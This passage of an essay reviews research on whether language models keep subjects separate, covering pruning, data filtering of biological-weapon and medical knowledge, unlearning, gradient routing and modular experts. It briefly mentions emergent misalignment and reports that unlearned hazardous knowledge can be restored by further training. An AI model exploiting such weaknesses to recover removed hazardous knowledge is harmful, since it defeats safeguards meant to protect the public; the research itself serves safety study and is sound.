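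Han and colleagues call their result modular but don't claim encapsulation. They expect the groups to work together. Their example is predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which may require logic, guessing someone's motive and working out the path of a bullet. Fodor thought no module could do this kind of open-ended reasoning.

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, raise a more basic problem. Suppose one network is best at law and another at medicine. An engineer could combine them in a larger network with a switch that sends each question to the right one. The result would be one model with one set of weights, but its two halves would work independently. Today's networks are large enough to contain such arrangements without anyone having planned them. Chemla and Nefdt say this threatens to "trivialize the notion of modularity", because it becomes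 hard to show whether modules are present.

The contract reviewer and the symptom checker have identical weights, so any fault in one is present in the other, but by Chemla and Nefdt's argument this doesn't guarantee that both services use the faulty part. Chemla and Nefdt wrote before the experiments described here, which provide some evidence on whether they do. In most of the models that Onami and colleagues studied, the neurons important for law and medicine overlapped, which would not happen if the two subjects used entirely separate halves of the network. Still, shared neurons don't guarantee shared function, because one neuron can contribute to different calculations. Comparing the top neurons for each task might also fail to reveal what the tasks share, such as the directions behind emergent misalignment, which are patterns across thousands of activations.

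Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that neural circuits commonly take on new purposes while keeping their original one, which he called neural reuse. Broca's area, which textbooks long described as a centre for speech, is also active when people prepare movements or recognise other people's actions. On Anderson's view, skills often differ in which regions work together, rather than each having a region of its own. Han and colleagues start from a more divided picture of the brain, although they acknowledge that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

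If language models reuse their parts in this way, a count of shared neurons would miss much of the difference between legal and medical work, because it ignores how the neurons combine. The contract reviewer and the symptom checker could use many of the same neurons and still process a lease and a fever quite differently. Faults in the shared neurons could still affect both services. For instance, a flaw in the neurons that handle subtraction could produce a wrong notice period in one and a wrong dose in the other.

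## Models built so that a domain is absent or separate

Ordinary language models are not built to keep subjects apart, so it is unsurprising that subjects share neurons in them. Some researchers have tried to separate subjects by cutting down a general model, withholding a subject from its training, or giving each subject its own weights. Their experiments show what separating two services requires and what each service loses.

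### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Engineers could avoid shared weights by training a new network for each domain. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, designed a task on which this approach fails. Their networks received 64 random bits (ones and zeros) and four switches, each assigned to a different group of four bits. The network had to determine whether a group contained an odd or an even number of ones when only its switch was on. It had to do the same for the 16 bits in all four groups combined when all four switches were on.

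The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. Another 40 also practised the four-bit problems, which made up four-fifths of their examples. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit problem, usually within 200 million examples. The short problems help because their answers are steps towards the long one. Let p be 1 for a group with an odd number of ones and 0 for a group with an even number. Then:

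answer for all 16 bits = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. A network that can already solve the four groups only has to combine four values. If a network is trained only on the long problem, it gets no reward for solving one group, because one group's result gives no information about the total.

Contract review may depend on simpler skills in a similar way. A reviewer has to read English, add numbers and understand how people ship goods, and a collection of contracts is poor training data for these skills. But Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They also point out that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text.

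### Cutting a general model down

If broad training has to come first, an engineer could train a general model and then prune it by deleting the parts that the narrow task doesn't need. This is harder when skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of bit problems, deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, and briefly retrained what was left. Even when they had pruned as far as that family allowed, the networks could often recover some skill at the other. The two families were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting weights.

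The researchers separated them better by training the network further before pruning. They trained it on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. The unwanted skill then did not return at any level of pruning.

They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's outputs. On a test of recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer training examples than distilled ones, and only pruning reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it to predict Python code. With the same model size and amount of Python text, this worked better than distilling a model with 8 billion weights or training from scratch. However, the comparison is biased towards pruning because it leaves out the general model's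 original training.

After retraining, Llama models with random parts deleted did about as well on Python as models without the parts that seemed least important for it. This is evidence against a separate store of Python skill. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment shows that a small model can keep one skill, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the others.

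### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer can prevent a model from learning a subject by removing the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list. This step took very little computation and let through more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, removing about 8% of the pretraining documents.

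The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original four-option test, so they also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The models trained on filtered text scored at about chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

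The most useful experiment for the question of domain specificity supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. This answers Samuels's question about whether a failed task reflects missing knowledge or missing machinery for using it. The filtered models lacked the facts but had kept the ability to use them.

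The questions were designed to be easy to answer with the abstract, so they test reading more than expert reasoning. Even with a textbook in its prompt, a filtered model might still fail at problems that a biologist needs years of practice to solve. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a database outside the model and connect it only for trusted users.

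### Filtering single words

Removing a whole document because one sentence is about the unwanted subject also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the model's input but didn't train it to predict them. In a stricter version, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

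For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the stricter version made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, meaning that an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text equally well. Filtering whole documents made learning medicine about 30 times less efficient. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtered models' scores fell slightly in biology and didn't noticeably change in subjects far from medicine.

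The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a topic. After brief training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of other questions. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

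A contract reviewer trained this way could therefore decline a question about a rash and lack the knowledge to answer it. It might also approve the hospital's plan to carry insulin in an unrefrigerated van, unless the contract or the firm's own documents mentioned that insulin spoils. Removing medical knowledge would separate the reviewer more fully from the symptom checker, but it would make the contract reviews worse.

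### Removing a subject after training

Most developers would prefer to remove a subject from a model they already have. Typical methods train the model further so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes that subject and stays the same otherwise. These methods can lower test scores as much as filtering does, but a modest amount of further training on the subject tends to restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text could also restore it, though the same training did not increase their filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

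This is consistent with removal after training leaving most of the knowledge in place and blocking access to it, as the wrapper experiments suggested. The prompt test also supports this reading. Circuit breaking, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues applied after training, stopped models from using biological facts even when the prompt contained them. Models trained on filtered data lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them.

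If a company used this method to turn the symptom checker's model into a contract reviewer, it would have weak grounds for claiming that the reviewer has no medical knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on leases might unintentionally restore some of that knowledge.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Developers can also let a model learn a subject but control which part of the network stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some weight updates during training, depending on what the text is about, so that text on a given subject changes only a chosen region of the network. Deleting that region afterwards should remove what the model learned about the subject.

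In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter version on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

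The finished model was worse at predicting biology than one trained without any biology articles, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. It was even worse at this than a model trained without those neighbouring subjects, yet it kept more knowledge of them. However, its general ability was only equal to that of an ordinary model with about 5% less training. Restoring the lost biology took seven times as much further training as it did when a standard method had removed it from an already trained model.

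The method works even when some labels are wrong, because text about a subject tends to change the weights that already handle that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this by confining Spanish to reserved weights in a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's remaining Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore:

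965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their model has a shared core and a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each layer adds up the outputs of its core and whichever modules the operator has switched on:

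output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

Each m is 1 for "on" or 0 for "off", so one training run provides 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects. Filtering would take a separate training run for each combination. In a model with 800 million weights, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject, and the rest of the model worked almost as well as an ordinary one. Adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well, but they interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once.

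In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out those about deadlines. The model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as a fully trained model had after 65% of its training, so most of what it needed came from stories about other subjects. The gap between included and omitted subjects was wider in larger models, probably because larger models learn more that is specific to each subject.

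The modules also share a core, which limits their independence. In the 800-million-weight experiment, text about the four subjects changed this core about half the time. A legal module and a medical module built this way would both use the core to read English and to reason, so a fault in it would affect both services. Roland and colleagues add that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap heavily, and that nobody knows whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would preserve the divisions.

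### Joining experts trained apart

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) separated subjects because hospitals and publishers may want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each contributor starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights, freezes it, and trains an additional expert alongside it on private data. A coordinator later combines the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. A contributor can withdraw by having its expert deleted, which removes its data from the model completely.

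The researchers also trained whole copies of the public model, each on one data set. The table compares some of these copies with the public model and the combined model.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Code | News writing | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 |
| Maths copy | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 28.0 |
| Code copy | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 28.2 |
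| News copy | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 26.9 |
| Creative writing copy | 31.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| Combined model | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 |

The news copy gained less than two points on news writing and lost almost twenty on general knowledge. The combined model avoided such losses and averaged 52.4 over all the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When the researchers deleted the news expert, news writing got worse and other abilities hardly changed. But the experts all share the same frozen attention layers, so they are only partly separate.

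Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that even this much separation was too strict for later training. They added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. When the researchers unfroze the layers that read and produce words, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning required them to unfreeze all the shared layers, and they then averaged the different versions of those layers.

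The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a single model retrained on everything. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other score by less than two. Because the experts are separate, a company could update its legal expert without retesting everything from the beginning. With only one expert active at a time, however, the overall score fell to 31.1. The model also grows with every subject added.

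Safety is closer to a disposition than a subject, and safety scores also rose in the experts trained for other domains. The original model scored 51.3 on safety. The safety expert, the only one with training aimed at safety, scored 94.6, while the experts for maths, code and tool use scored between 75 and 79. These other experts may have become more cautious because the researchers mixed general conversations into their training.

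Cao and colleagues built the closest example of a law firm and a clinic sharing a model. They added a legal expert and a biomedical expert to Llama-3.1-8B, each a copy of the model's original feed-forward block, and used 256 examples per domain to train the router to avoid the wrong expert. Each domain's training then changed only its own expert and the router. The model's average biomedical score rose from 66.18 to 68.42 and its average legal score from 60.30 to 68.96, both higher than with adapters. The router could still send a legal question to the original block, so the legal expert didn't have to contain everything needed to answer it.

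Experts can also form useful groups without anyone naming the subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) assumes that the words in one document usually concern the same subject. During training, the router chose a limited pool of experts for each document, and every word in the document had to use experts from that pool. With 128 experts in each layer, the finished model performed about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the model's score on that subject fell by about one percentage point, compared with ten for the ordinary model. A quarter of the experts was enough for one subject, but this doesn't show that those experts were useless for others.

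### Networks trained on one kind of data

The network trained only on protein sequences is still the clearest case of a domain-specific system, because it never had a legal ability that pruning could miss or later training could uncover. All the methods above start with or produce a model that reads ordinary language. If someone fine-tuned the protein network on leases, it would have to learn English first, and the time this took would be good evidence that the legal ability had been absent.

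Its inputs and outputs are narrow for the same reason, so it doesn't need a prompt telling it to decline legal questions. It also can't explain a prediction to a patient or read the contract under which a laboratory supplied a sample. Training on a single domain suits proteins because a large collection of sequences probably contains the simpler patterns on which the harder ones depend. It suits lease review less well, because a collection of leases doesn't contain most of what a good reviewer knows about the world.

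### What separation costs

Developers mostly adapt general models because someone else has already paid for the broad training. The invented trillion-dollar figures in the debate about comprehensive AI services were meant to illustrate this. Hou and Wang describe adapters on a frozen model as the dominant choice for companies with limited budgets, because adapters are cheap to train and store. A filtered model, by contrast, requires a new pretraining run, and a mistake in the filter may require another.

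Running costs can reverse the comparison. Michaud and colleagues note that a coding assistant carries a great deal of knowledge it never uses, and the operator pays for the memory and computation on every request. A smaller model becomes worthwhile when:

number of requests > extra cost of specialising / saving per request

If a company spends $200,000 on pruning, retraining and testing a model, and the smaller model saves a tenth of a cent per page, the company has to process 200 million pages to break even. Few law firms would reach that number, but a business that scans documents for thousands of firms might. A small model may also be the only option on a device with little memory. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, idle experts still take up memory, which is one reason Wang and colleagues wanted subsets of experts that work alone.

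Rathi and Radford faced this choice when they had to label every token in a pretraining collection and the general model that supplied their first labels was too expensive to run on all of it. They trained a pair of small models, with 122 million weights in total, to identify medical tokens. The pair scored 0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a general-purpose model with 395 million weights scored 0.794. Training the small models on extra medical text raised their score by only 0.004 and slightly lowered it on a second test. Most of their advantage therefore seems to have come from a design suited to labelling tokens rather than from specializing in medicine.

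A company that needs a small model still has a reason to make it from a large one, because pruning and distillation reuse training that someone has already paid for. A pruned contract reviewer may be too small to give medical advice but still have the tendencies of the general model it came from, including any that the symptom checker also has.
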